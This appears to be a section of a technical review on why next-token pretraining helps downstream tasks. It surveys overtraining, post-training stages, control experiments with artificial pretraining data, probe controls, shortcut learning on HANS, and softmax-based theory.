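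The snapshots came from one training run in which the learning rate fell over time, so they differed in learning rate as well as in number of tokens. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained small networks of 15 to 90 million weights from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens, each with its own complete learning-rate schedule. They then added the same amount of random noise to the weights of each. The longer a network had trained, the more the noise raised its perplexity. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate also raised perplexity more in networks that had trained longer. Beyond some point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

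A simplified network shows how this can happen. Suppose it learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, as in the theory of word2vec. One pattern has strength 1 in the pretraining data and strength 3 in the fine-tuning data, and the loss is the squared error. If pretraining stops before the network learns this pattern, its learned strength stays at zero, even during fine-tuning, and the pattern adds $1^2=1$ to the pretraining loss. If pretraining continues, the network learns the pattern, fine-tuning moves its learned strength to 3, and the pattern adds $(3-1)^2=4$. More pretraining therefore leads to a higher pretraining loss after fine-tuning. The example explains why the network forgets more, but not why it also follows instructions less well, because here fine-tuning works better once the network has learned the pattern.

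A lower learning rate during fine-tuning reduces the damage but can limit what the network learns from the new task. Even when Springer and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each small network, very long pretraining worsened results on two of the six fine-tuning tasks. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) attributes the problem to gradually lowering the learning rate during pretraining, which makes the network sharper and so more likely to forget.

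It is unclear how much this affects larger networks. Springer and colleagues saw no decline in a network with 7 billion weights trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B. *K2-Horizon* (2026) provides a partial test, since it describes a network with 3.7 billion weights pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, or about 5,900 per weight. After further training, this network led other small open models by a wide margin on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Very long pretraining therefore doesn't rule out strong results, although a shorter run might have done even better.

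### What later training adds

In late 2026, developers still begin by training a network to predict tokens, as the first of several stages. DeepSeek pretrained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens. It then trained separate specialist models with supervised fine-tuning, which uses requests paired with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which has the model write its own answers and raises the probability of those that score well. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports more than ten specialists, covering areas such as mathematics and code. Finally, DeepSeek combined the specialists into one model by training it to match their predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the same order in less detail, with pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning to make the model an assistant.

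Supervised fine-tuning usually still trains the model to predict the next token. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes computing the loss only on the assistant's part of each example. It attributes the way the model responds to this stage, and gains in mathematics and code to reinforcement learning. A finished model's score on a mathematics test therefore reflects fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

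Testing the model before these stages does not isolate the effect of predicting ordinary text either. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's pretraining tokens were synthetic, and its developers chose the data mix based on predicted benchmark scores. They also added records of AI agents at work before post-training. Anthropic's training data include text written by other models. Such text can bring what those models learned from instructions and reinforcement learning into another model's pretraining.

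*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) separates the effects of the training stages by controlling all the data in each. With the same total computation, mid-training, which uses more selected text and comes between pretraining and reinforcement learning, followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8 per cent better than reinforcement learning alone on hard problems unlike those in training. Reinforcement learning could extend a skill to a new kind of context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from this and related work that mid-training can supply missing skills, which reinforcement learning then strengthens and combines. If one stage works only because of another, the final score cannot be divided into fixed shares for each.

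*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) compares Olmo-3-7B, an open model, before and after reinforcement learning. The model solved 41.7 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before this training and 75.1 per cent after it. Each version then completed solutions that the other had begun, taking over just after the first blank line. The original model roughly matched the trained model's accuracy when it continued the trained model's openings, while the trained model scored only 43.7 per cent when it continued the original's.

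Most of the gain in this case therefore depended on how a solution began. The original model could already complete the rest, so reinforcement learning seems mainly to have taught it to start in ways that led to the right answer. However, an opening can contain the plan for a solution, and choosing a good plan is part of mathematical ability.

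## Control experiments: what pretraining contributes

Pretraining can raise a downstream score in at least three ways. The network may learn something about language, such as which words have similar meanings. It may learn a skill that works on any sequence, such as finding an earlier token and copying it. Or it may end up with weights that are easier to train than random ones. Dai and Le's results on DBpedia fit this last explanation, because an LSTM without pretraining did equally well once it had to predict the label at every step. Comparing a network with and without pretraining cannot show how much each of the three contributes. Researchers have therefore pretrained networks on data that lacks some property of language and measured how much of the gain remains.

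### Learning Spanish from music and brackets

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs to predict the next token of piano music, computer code and other data. They then froze the LSTM layers and trained only the word vectors on Spanish. Word vectors cannot combine information from different words, so any skill in using context had to come from the earlier training. The last column shows how much each kind of data closed the gap in log loss between pretraining on random words and pretraining on Spanish.

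| Data in the first stage | Perplexity on Spanish | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Random words, as frequent as in Spanish | 493 | 0% |
| Piano music | 256 | 29% |
| Nested brackets | 171 | 47% |
| Paired brackets without nesting | 170 | 47% |
| Java code, without comments | 139 | 56% |
| Turkish | 118 | 64% |
| English | 85 | 78% |
| Spanish | 52 | 100% |

The "brackets" are pairs of identical numbers. Nested pairs close in reverse order, as in "3 7 7 3", while crossing pairs can overlap, as in "3 7 3 7". Text with crossing pairs closed almost half of the gap, even though it differs from the random words only in that every token comes twice. The LSTM seems to have learned to look back for a particular earlier token, and nesting added nothing to this.

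Pretraining on any of the twelve human languages worked better than pretraining on music, code or brackets. Languages with grammar close to Spanish did best, and Portuguese gave a perplexity of 61. Shared words cannot explain this, because Papadimitriou and Jurafsky numbered the words of each language separately. So part of what transferred was specific to language.

Random words are a weak baseline, though. Training on them teaches an LSTM to ignore earlier words, which may make it perform worse than an untrained LSTM. Papadimitriou and Jurafsky did not test an untrained one.

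### Brackets before text

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) included that baseline in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*. They trained transformers briefly on artificial data and then trained all the weights on English. The best artificial data had many types of bracket, which all had to close but could cross, as in "([)]". After 500 steps on this data, a network with a billion weights needed 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33 per cent fewer than the 1.63 billion that a network trained only on English needed to reach the same loss.

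Training the network on random strings in the first stage made it worse than skipping that stage, and extra English text helped less than brackets. Hu and colleagues also generated sequences from unigram, bigram and trigram models of the bracket data. These helped less than the real brackets, so short-range statistics do not account for the whole gain.

They then identified the attention heads, or separate sets of attention weights, that mattered most for the brackets. After training the network on English, they disabled half of its heads. It predicted English better with the bracket heads left on than with a random half left on. The network had therefore reused what it learned from brackets, a result we would not expect if pretraining only made later training easier. A related study, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025),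 also finds that attention layers transfer most consistently. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) gives a similar explanation for transfer from music.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained language models on grids of symbols in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates each cell from its neighbours. Starting with 164 million tokens of this data improved language modelling by up to 6 per cent, more than starting with 1.6 billion tokens of text.

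Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, traced much of this gain to the starting weights. They repeated one of the experiments and found a 5.4 per cent improvement in perplexity. Giving the token vectors smaller random starting values then improved the network without automata by 9.0 per cent, and the automata no longer made any difference.

With starting weights tuned for every method, artificial data made from brackets and automata still helped when the network had only 50 or 100 million tokens of English, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens. When the artificial data and the English text shared a fixed amount of computation, the artificial data never lowered the final loss. Even repeating the same 100 million tokens of English was a better use of the computation.

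Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, found more lasting gains. They trained networks with 3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. Training them on brackets first raised the average score on ten tests by 1.2 points with one text mixture and 1.6 with another. With 7 billion weights, the average gain was 0.6 points.

A better grasp of grammar does not explain these gains. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested 12 combinations of network size and text mixture. All 12 became better at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in the text, but only one showed a stable improvement in telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Pretraining on cellular automata, which have no grammar, helped about as much as pretraining on brackets. Pretraining on removing duplicates from a list, which requires knowing whether a token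 has occurred but not where, lowered the average by 7.2 points.

Of the two 2026 studies, the one by Stern and colleagues mostly measured log loss, and the one by Yamaguchi and colleagues mostly measured test scores. But Stern and colleagues also saw no gain in test scores for a network with 881 million weights trained on 50 billion tokens, and they point out that Yamaguchi and colleagues did not vary the starting weights. It is therefore unknown whether the gains in large networks would persist with better starting weights.

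### Nonsense words teach copying

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) removed natural language from pretraining. They made documents from 5,000 three-letter strings such as "aaa" and "baa", chosen at random. They pretrained a small version of T5 to perform 21 operations on these documents, such as copying the first sentence or the sentence that contained a keyword, and then trained it to summarise real texts. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human one.

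| Network and pretraining | News, long summaries | News, short summaries | Film reviews | Basketball reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, none | 9.9 | 15.5 | 10.2 | 4.0 |
| T5, nonsense | 35.2 | 20.4 | 15.7 | 39.1 |
| T5, same operations on Wikipedia text | 34.1 | 22.3 | 19.2 | 38.6 |
| T5, Google's original pretraining | 39.4 | 29.2 | 24.7 | 37.5 |
| LSTM that can copy words, none | 29.7 | 17.7 | 19.6 | 30.6 |

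Pretraining on nonsense text gave, on average, 95 per cent of the original T5's gain on the two tasks with long summaries and 37 per cent on the two with short ones. Krishna and colleagues suggest that pretraining may help mainly by giving the network better starting weights.

Control experiments suggest, more specifically, that pretraining helped by teaching the network to copy. In another pretraining task, the network received a nonsense document with a passage hidden and had to write out the whole document. It then scored 34.5 on the news articles with long summaries. When it had to write only the hidden passage during pretraining, which required no copying, it scored 10.2, about the same as without pretraining.

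The LSTM in the last row has a built-in mechanism for copying words from the input. It scored 29.7 without pretraining, and pretraining on the 21 operations, applied to nonsense text, raised this only to 29.8. T5 had only 10,000 news articles to learn summarisation from, apparently too few for it to learn copying as well. So T5 seems to have learned to copy from the nonsense text, and its very low scores without pretraining make this look more impressive than it is.

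### Shuffled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, pretrained the masked-word network RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with every word moved to a different place within its sentence. They then fine-tuned it on normal text. The last column shows how often the pretrained network, without fine-tuning, gave the right form of a verb a higher probability than the wrong one, as in "the dogs near the gate *bark*". Guessing would give 50 per cent.

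| Pretraining text | Inference | Sentiment | Same meaning (PAWS) | Verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.1 | 93.8 | 94.5 | 91.2 |
| Shuffled within sentences | 82.6 | 90.4 | 89.7 | 59.0 |
| Random words with normal frequencies | 71.9 | 83.2 | 58.6 | 65.4 |
| None | 65.7 | 82.0 | 56.6 | – |

Pretraining on shuffled text gave between 72 and 87 per cent of the gain from ordinary text on the three fine-tuned tasks. Pretraining on random words gave far less, so most of the benefit came from learning which words occur together in a sentence. Latent semantic analysis and word2vec rely on much the same information.

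PAWS is the surprising case because only word order separates the meanings of its sentence pairs, as in "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". The network must have learned to use word order during fine-tuning. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by shuffling the fine-tuning text too, which lowered accuracy on PAWS and most other tasks.

On verb forms, by contrast, the network could not make up for what it had missed and did little better than guessing. Pretraining on normal text therefore does teach grammar, but knowing grammar improves performance on common downstream tasks only slightly.

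### How much outside text is necessary

In *Downstream Datasets Make Surprisingly Good Pretraining Corpora*, Krishna, Garg and colleagues (2022) pretrained a small ELECTRA network (14 million weights) only on the text of the downstream task, then fine-tuned it on the same text with labels.

| Task | No pretraining | The task's own text | Books and Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, accuracy | 91.8 | 94.3 | 93.7 |
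| Inference, accuracy | 65.5 | 78.4 | 82.3 |
| Same meaning (PAWS), accuracy | 50.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Question answering, F1 | 15.8 | 63.0 | 76.0 |

Pretraining on the task's own text did better than pretraining on books and Wikipedia on seven of ten classification datasets, and on average gave 104 per cent of the gain from books and Wikipedia. That average can mislead because some of the gains are tiny. On news topics, 131 per cent means a gain of 2.6 points instead of 2.0. On question answering, finding names and two tests of common sense, the share was between 71 and 78 per cent. For a larger RoBERTa network, it was between 40 and 78 per cent.

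Krishna and colleagues also fine-tuned these networks on other tasks. Pretraining on 27 megabytes of news stories gave a GLUE average of 74.3, compared with 53.2 for random weights and 79.4 for pretraining on books and Wikipedia. The small news corpus therefore produced about 80 per cent of the gain over random weights that books and Wikipedia did.

This experiment removes the outside text, but a network can still learn a good deal of English from 27 megabytes of news. It shows that a huge corpus is often unnecessary when there is plenty of labelled data for fine-tuning. Prompting is different because it involves no fine-tuning, and Krishna and colleagues accept that GPT-3's zero-shot results suggest knowledge gained from pretraining.

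### From text to pictures

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) used GPT-2 for tasks where knowledge of English should not help, such as labelling pictures and classifying proteins. They froze its attention and feedforward layers and trained only the input and output layers, the position vectors and some scaling weights. For one picture task, the trained weights made up 0.086 per cent of the network. They reported that this partly frozen network did about as well as transformers with all their weights trained on the task.

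Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, found that this result depended on the learning rate. Lu and colleagues had used a rate of 0.001 for nearly every task. Rothermel and colleagues tried rates from 0.000001 to 0.01 and chose the best for each network on validation data:

| Network | Nested sums on lists | Pictures in small patches | Pictures one pixel at a time |
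|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained on text | 46.1 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| All weights trained, random start | 57.6 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| All weights trained, pretrained start | 56.3 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Networks that trained all their weights collapsed on the pixel task at a learning rate slightly above 0.001. At any lower rate, they would have outperformed the frozen networks. The claim that a frozen language model can match full training therefore fails.

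The results support a smaller claim, that text pretraining helped the frozen network on every task and raised the fully trained network's accuracy on the single-pixel task by 5.8 points. That task requires the network to relate 1,024 separate tokens, so the gain may come from a general skill in combining distant tokens. The experiment can't rule out that the pretrained weights were just easier to train, which would explain the gain equally well.

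### Random labels for probes

Probes also need controls, because a probe may simply memorise each word's label. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe learning that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb".

Hewitt and Liang's random-label control, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), gives each word a random label and keeps it the same wherever the word occurs. If "dog" gets the label "adverb", every "dog" in the corpus is labelled an adverb. The network cannot have learned these labels in pretraining, so the probe has to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's scores on real and random labels its selectivity. With invented numbers, a probe that scores 97 on real labels and 92 on random ones has a selectivity of 5, while one that scores 96 and 71 has a selectivity of 25.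 The second probe's score on real labels is much better evidence about the features. Hewitt and Liang found that simple linear probes were more selective than probes with hidden layers, at similar accuracy.

Pimentel and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that the random task differs from the real one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the random task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is simply to memorise each word's label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48 per cent on random labels, although other tests had suggested that it could learn little by itself. The paper therefore questions whether success on random labels always comes from the probe. Features that identify each word precisely would also make the random labels easier to learn.

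As a different check, Sinha and colleagues trained probes to identify which word each word in a sentence depends on. The probes were 80.4 per cent accurate on features from the normal network and 74.2 per cent accurate on features from the network pretrained on random words, which could not have learned anything about sentences. Most of the 80.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence of what pretraining taught the network.

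Researchers still use Hewitt and Liang's idea, adapting the control to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched back into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

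### High scores from word overlap

A fine-tuned network can also do well on a task without the ability that the task is meant to test. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected this of natural language inference, and built a test called HANS from sentence pairs on which simple rules fail. One such pair is:

- The doctor was paid by the actor.
- The doctor paid the actor.

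"The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. A system that answers "implies" whenever the first sentence contains every word of the second will get this pair wrong. To get it right, the system has to account for "was" and "by", which reverse the roles. The same rule gives the right answer for "The doctor paid the actor yesterday", which does imply the second sentence. A system using the rule would score well on a test set with many pairs like that and few like the first. HANS also covers two narrower rules, which answer "implies" when the second sentence is an unbroken run of words from the first, or a complete phrase or clause in it.

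Networks fine-tuned on MultiNLI, including BERT, did very poorly on HANS. BERT's accuracy of about 84 per cent on MultiNLI therefore overstates how well it had learned to tell whether one sentence implies another.

Later networks do well on PAWS, which also pairs sentences with nearly the same words, with RoBERTa scoring 94.5 per cent and the small ELECTRA network 97.3. Both had been fine-tuned on PAWS examples. HANS, by contrast, tests networks on a kind of pair that is rare in their fine-tuning data. Even the ELECTRA network trained on no text outside PAWS scored 97.5. The failure on HANS may therefore be due as much to the fine-tuning examples as to the pretrained features. PAWS also has shortcuts, as Sinha and colleagues cite evidence that the distance between swapped words reveals some of the answers.

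### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A model can also predict accurately without learning the law behind its data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the paths of planets and asked whether it had learned Newtonian mechanics. In a test called an inductive bias probe, they gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. A network that had organised its features around Newton's law should have extrapolated to the correct forces between bodies. The transformer predicted the paths very well, but the formula that best fitted its force predictions made no physical sense.

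A circular orbit shows why good predictions do not require the law of gravity. If a planet moves through an angle θ at each step, its position relative to the centre satisfies

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos(\theta)\,x_t-x_{t-1}$$

If θ = 60°, then 2 cos θ = 1. The formula gives (−0.5, 0.87) from (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), which is correct. The angle comes from the last two positions, so the formula doesn't use masses or forces. It would work just as well if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

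The test shows what a network learns most easily from a few examples, so it may miss information about forces that would take more data to bring out. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that the term "world model" is often vague, and that the failure persisted with 20 billion tokens of training data for unclear reasons. The cause could be the transformer's design or the way it represents positions, rather than next-step prediction itself. Still, Vafa and colleagues found that networks that did better on their test also did better when fine-tuned on tasks that depend on the underlying laws, so the test measures something relevant to transfer.

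### Which gains survive

Most of pretraining's gains on text classification remain without word order or a large outside corpus, but they shrink sharply when the usual patterns of word co-occurrence are removed. Pretraining also helps by teaching models to look back and copy, which they can learn without language data.

Other gains depend on real text. Learning to choose verb forms requires pretraining on sentences in their normal word order, and most of the original T5's advantage on short summaries disappears when nonsense replaces real text in pretraining. The controls are evidence against the claims that a frozen language model matches a fully trained one on images, that bracket training helps by teaching grammar, and that artificial data is worth its computation when text is plentiful. Most of the experiments on real text used masked-word prediction or ELECTRA's task, so they are better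 evidence about pretraining in general than about next-word prediction.

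## Why predicting words should yield useful features

The softmax formula partly explains why learning to predict the next word should help with other tasks. Control experiments can show which gains depend on real text, but they don't explain why the learning transfers.

### A classifier inside the output layer

A neural language model turns a text into a hidden vector $h$ and compares it with an output vector $u_w$ for each word $w$:

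$$P(w\mid\text{text})=\frac{e^{u_w\cdot h}}{\sum_i e^{u_i\cdot h}}$$

The denominator is the same for every word, so dividing one probability by another cancels it. For the words "good" and "bad" after a film review, this gives

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}=(u_{\text{good}}-u_{\text{bad}})\cdot h$$

The left side is the log-odds of the two words, and the right side is a linear classifier on $h$ whose weights are already in the output layer. If the model makes "good" more probable than "bad" after favourable reviews and less probable after unfavourable ones, this classifier can distinguish the two kinds of review.

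For example, a three-word vocabulary might have the output vectors (1, 0.5) for "good", (−1, 0.5) for "bad" and (0, 3) for "the". The classifier's weights would then be (2, 0).

| | Favourable review, h = (0.8, 1) | Unfavourable review, h = (−0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "the" | 0.820 | 0.844 |
| Probability of "good" | 0.150 | 0.042 |
| Probability of "bad" | 0.030 | 0.114 |
| Log-odds of "good" over "bad" | 1.6 | −1.0 |

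The model's favourite next word is "the" in both cases, so its top guess doesn't reveal the sentiment, but the log-odds do.

The formula holds for any softmax model, even an untrained one, but it takes training to make the log-odds depend on the review in the right way. The argument also covers only properties that affect the next word. A report of a merger and a report of an operation could have almost the same $h$ if both lead up to the word "done". Zhang and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to add a prompt asking what the sentence means "in one word", so that the next word depends on the whole sentence.

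### From good predictions to good classification

Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, turned this idea into a theorem. They call a classification task natural if a linear classifier can solve it from the true next-word probabilities. More exactly, let $p^*$ be the list of those probabilities after a text, and let $v$ hold one weight per word. A task is $(\tau,B)$-natural if some $v$ with no weight larger than $B$ in size has an average classification loss of at most $\tau$:

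$$\min_{|v_w|\le B}\;\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(v\cdot p^*,\,y)\bigr]\le\tau$$

Here $y$ is the label, 1 or −1, and $\ell$ is a standard loss for classifiers. $B$ has to be large when the words that indicate the label are rare. If the probabilities of "good" and "bad" differ by only 0.01, the classifier needs weights of 100 and −100 to reach a score of 1. Adding "This movie is" to the end of the review makes adjectives more likely, and if this increases the difference to 0.1, weights of 10 and −10 are enough.

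The theorem concerns a language model whose average log loss exceeds the lowest possible value by at most $\varepsilon$. A linear classifier on this model's predicted probabilities can achieve

$$\text{classification loss}\le\tau+B\sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\gamma}}$$

$\gamma$ measures how well the language model's text covers the task's texts. If the task's texts are film reviews, and film reviews make up a thousandth of the language model's text, $\gamma$ is 0.001.

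The proof has three steps. First, a small excess log loss means that the predicted probabilities are close to the true ones on average, and this step produces the square root. Second, in the worst case, all the error falls on the task's texts, which is why $\gamma$ appears. Third, because no weight exceeds $B$, small errors in the probabilities can change the classifier's score only a little.

The bound is too loose to predict real scores. With $B=10$, keeping the second term below 0.1 requires an excess log loss below 0.00005 when $\gamma=1$ and below 0.00000005 when $\gamma=0.001$. An excess of 0.1 gives a bound above 4, which is useless because a classifier that always outputs zero has a hinge loss of only 1. Saunshi and colleagues also prove a tighter version for models whose errors are not concentrated on the task's texts.

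The assumption that common tasks are natural is easier to check. Saunshi and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the outputs of a small GPT-2, with these percentages of correct answers:

| Input to the classifier | Sentiment | Sentiment, with prompt | News topics | News topics, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vector | 87.5 | 89.4 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Average output vector | 83.3 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 88.2 |
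| Probabilities of up to 30 relevant words | 82.6 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 |
| Probabilities of one or two words per class | 78.7 | 79.1 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| 768 random combinations of all the probabilities | 67.5 | 76.4 | 58.5 | 63.7 |

The probabilities of about thirty words are enough to classify most texts correctly, so both tasks are roughly natural. Prompts helped in nearly every case, as the role of $B$ suggests.

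The hidden vector did best, and the theory doesn't explain why. For softmax models, the strongest guarantee applies to the average of the output vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The hidden vector would share this guarantee if the two were linearly related, but the best linear fit left between 18 and 39 per cent of the average vector's squared length unexplained. The result fits Liu and colleagues' finding that features can contain useful information that the predictions lack. The theorem also treats the network as a black box, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning or the choice of architecture. It only limits how badly a good language model can do, so it can't show that another objective would do worse.

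### What accurate prediction reveals about words

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, asks what information the objective forces into the word vectors, whatever the later task. The starting point is Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{context}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{context})\,P(\text{context})}{P(w)}$$

A model that accurately predicts words from contexts therefore determines how often each word occurs in each context. In the made-up corpus used earlier for the PMI formula, "coffee" occurs 30 times with "black" and 10 times with "played", while "piano" occurs 10 times with "black" and 50 times with "played". So "black" makes up 75 per cent of the contexts of "coffee" but 17 per cent of those of "piano".

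Wang compares such distributions by their Hellinger distance, $H$, which is 0 for words with identical contexts and 1 for words that share none:

$$H^2=1-\sum_c\sqrt{P(c\mid w_1)\,P(c\mid w_2)}$$

For "coffee" and "piano", $H$ is 0.44. Wang's main theorem ties this distance to the squared distance $D$ between the two words' output vectors:

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-b^2D/8}}-r\;\le\;H\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-B^2D/8}}+r\qquad\qquad r=\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{p_{\min}}}$$

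Here $\varepsilon$ is the excess log loss and $p_{\min}$ is the frequency of the rarer word. When $r$ is small, words with similar contexts must have nearby vectors and words with different contexts must have distant ones. The theorem assumes a softmax over dot products. It also assumes that the hidden vectors vary enough, but not too much, in every direction that separates words; the constants $b$ and $B$ express these limits. (This $B$ is unrelated to the one in the theorem of Saunshi and colleagues.)

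The term $r$ grows quickly as words become rarer. With an excess log loss of 0.0001, $r$ is 0.1 for a word that makes up 1 per cent of the text and 1 for a word that makes up 0.01 per cent. The theorem guarantees nothing once $r$ reaches 1. Wang tested the theory on an artificial language of 48 tokens, divided into 16 groups of three, where the tokens within each group had identical contexts. The distances between the groups' vectors had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the true differences between their contexts. But even the best network had an excess log loss of 0.074, which makes $r$ about 1.9 for a token of average frequency, so the vectors captured far more than the theorem guarantees. Wang leaves tests on large language models to future work.

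Wang derives guarantees for three uses of a trained model, each with further assumptions:

- **Generating text.** An accurate model puts most of its probability on plausible tokens, so later training on rewards has fewer options to choose between. The proof assumes that every context has at most $k$ plausible tokens, each with a probability of at least $1/k$, and that all others have a probability of exactly zero. Real text doesn't fit this.
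- **Grouping words.** A clustering program can recover groups of words with similar contexts if the groups are far enough apart and no word is too rare.
- **Labelling tokens with a linear probe.** In "traveled to Jordan", other place names would also fit the last position, and together they are evidence that "Jordan" is a place. A linear probe can use this evidence if words that favour the same label have similar contexts.

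The last guarantee also requires the correct labels to agree closely with the evidence from the words that would fit, which resembles the requirement that a task be natural. In both theories, prediction helps with classification because the likely words already reflect the label. Wang's results apply equally to next-token and masked-token prediction, since the context can be the text before the token or on both sides of it.

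Accurate prediction doesn't determine every property of the vectors. Multiplying all the hidden vectors by an invertible matrix and all the output vectors by its inverse transpose leaves every prediction unchanged but can change the distances between word vectors. The network's design and training determine which of these equally predictive sets of vectors it learns.

### Features for later tokens

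A network trained on next-token prediction can also learn features that are no use for the immediate next token. In "the dogs near the gate bark", knowing that "dogs" is plural hardly helps to predict "near", but it helps four words later to predict "bark". Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, divide the training signal for a feature at a given position into three parts:

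- **Direct learning:** the feature improves the prediction of the next token.
- **Pre-caching:** later positions use the feature through attention, so their errors also adjust the weights that compute it.
- **Circuit sharing:** the network uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful in one place also appears where it isn't needed.

To test these mechanisms, they blocked pre-caching by preventing errors on later tokens from adjusting earlier computations, and limited circuit sharing by giving early and late positions separate weights. In one artificial task, each sequence began with random tokens, followed by tokens chosen from those that had most often come after "A". Recording whether the previous token was "A" doesn't help predict the random tokens, but it is essential for predicting the later ones. Without pre-caching, two-layer networks could not learn the task.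 Probes for whether the previous token was "A" did worst when both mechanisms were blocked.

Rofin and colleagues then studied a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, so the network doesn't need them for its next prediction. Probes could still recover the state of these squares, though less well than that of the others. The direct part of the training signal had no measurable effect on the features for the unneeded squares, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both strengthened those features.

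On simple children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised a small transformer's log loss from 2.53 to 3.29, roughly doubling its perplexity, but probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about as well as before. This suggests that simple syntax can come from direct learning and circuit sharing, while predicting stories accurately requires features that later positions can use.

This doesn't mean the network plans its next words. In Google's Gemma 2, a language model with about 2 billion weights, Rofin and colleagues found that features with relatively large effects on later predictions were less useful than others for guessing upcoming tokens in advance.

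### A graph task that next-token training fails

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, describe a simple task in which the training signal fails to produce a feature that the very next token requires. Several separate paths lead out from a central node, and the network has to write down the one that ends at a given goal. With two paths, an example might be:

1. The paths are 7 → 3 → 9 → 5 and 7 → 8 → 2 → 6. The network receives their edges in random order, say 2→6, 7→3, 9→5, 7→8, 3→9, 8→2.
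2. It also receives the start, 7, and the goal, 5. The correct answer is 7, 3, 9, 5.
3. To choose 3 instead of 8 after 7, it has to look ahead. The easiest way is to work backwards from the goal: 9 leads to 5, 3 leads to 9, and 7 leads to 3.
4. During training, the network always receives the correct answer so far. To predict 9, it only has to find the edge that begins with 3. It can then predict 5 from the edge that begins with 9.

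The network quickly learns this lookup for the later nodes, after which its errors on them no longer help it learn the route. Only the first choice still requires working backwards, and getting only some of the backward steps right doesn't improve that choice. With ten possible operations at each of five steps, perhaps only one of the 100,000 combinations would lower the loss.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a recurrent network, on 200,000 graphs until they fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, the networks did no better than picking a path at random, which meant about 20 per cent accuracy with five paths. Even a pretrained GPT-2 failed. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. This is strong evidence that they had learned to look up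 each following step rather than to find the route to the goal.

Two changes to the training support the same explanation. The first made the networks write the path backwards from the goal, which turned each step into a simple lookup, and accuracy rose sharply. The second replaced the answer in the input with dummy tokens, so the networks had to predict every node from the graph alone. This was usually too hard, but on some of the easier graphs the networks learned the task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal.

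In this failure, training never produces a good predictor. A more familiar objection is that even a good predictor makes small errors, which accumulate as it generates text. With a 1 per cent chance of error per token, a text of 200 tokens has an 87 per cent chance of containing at least one. The chain rule guarantees that a perfect next-token predictor exists for any kind of text, but not that training will find it.

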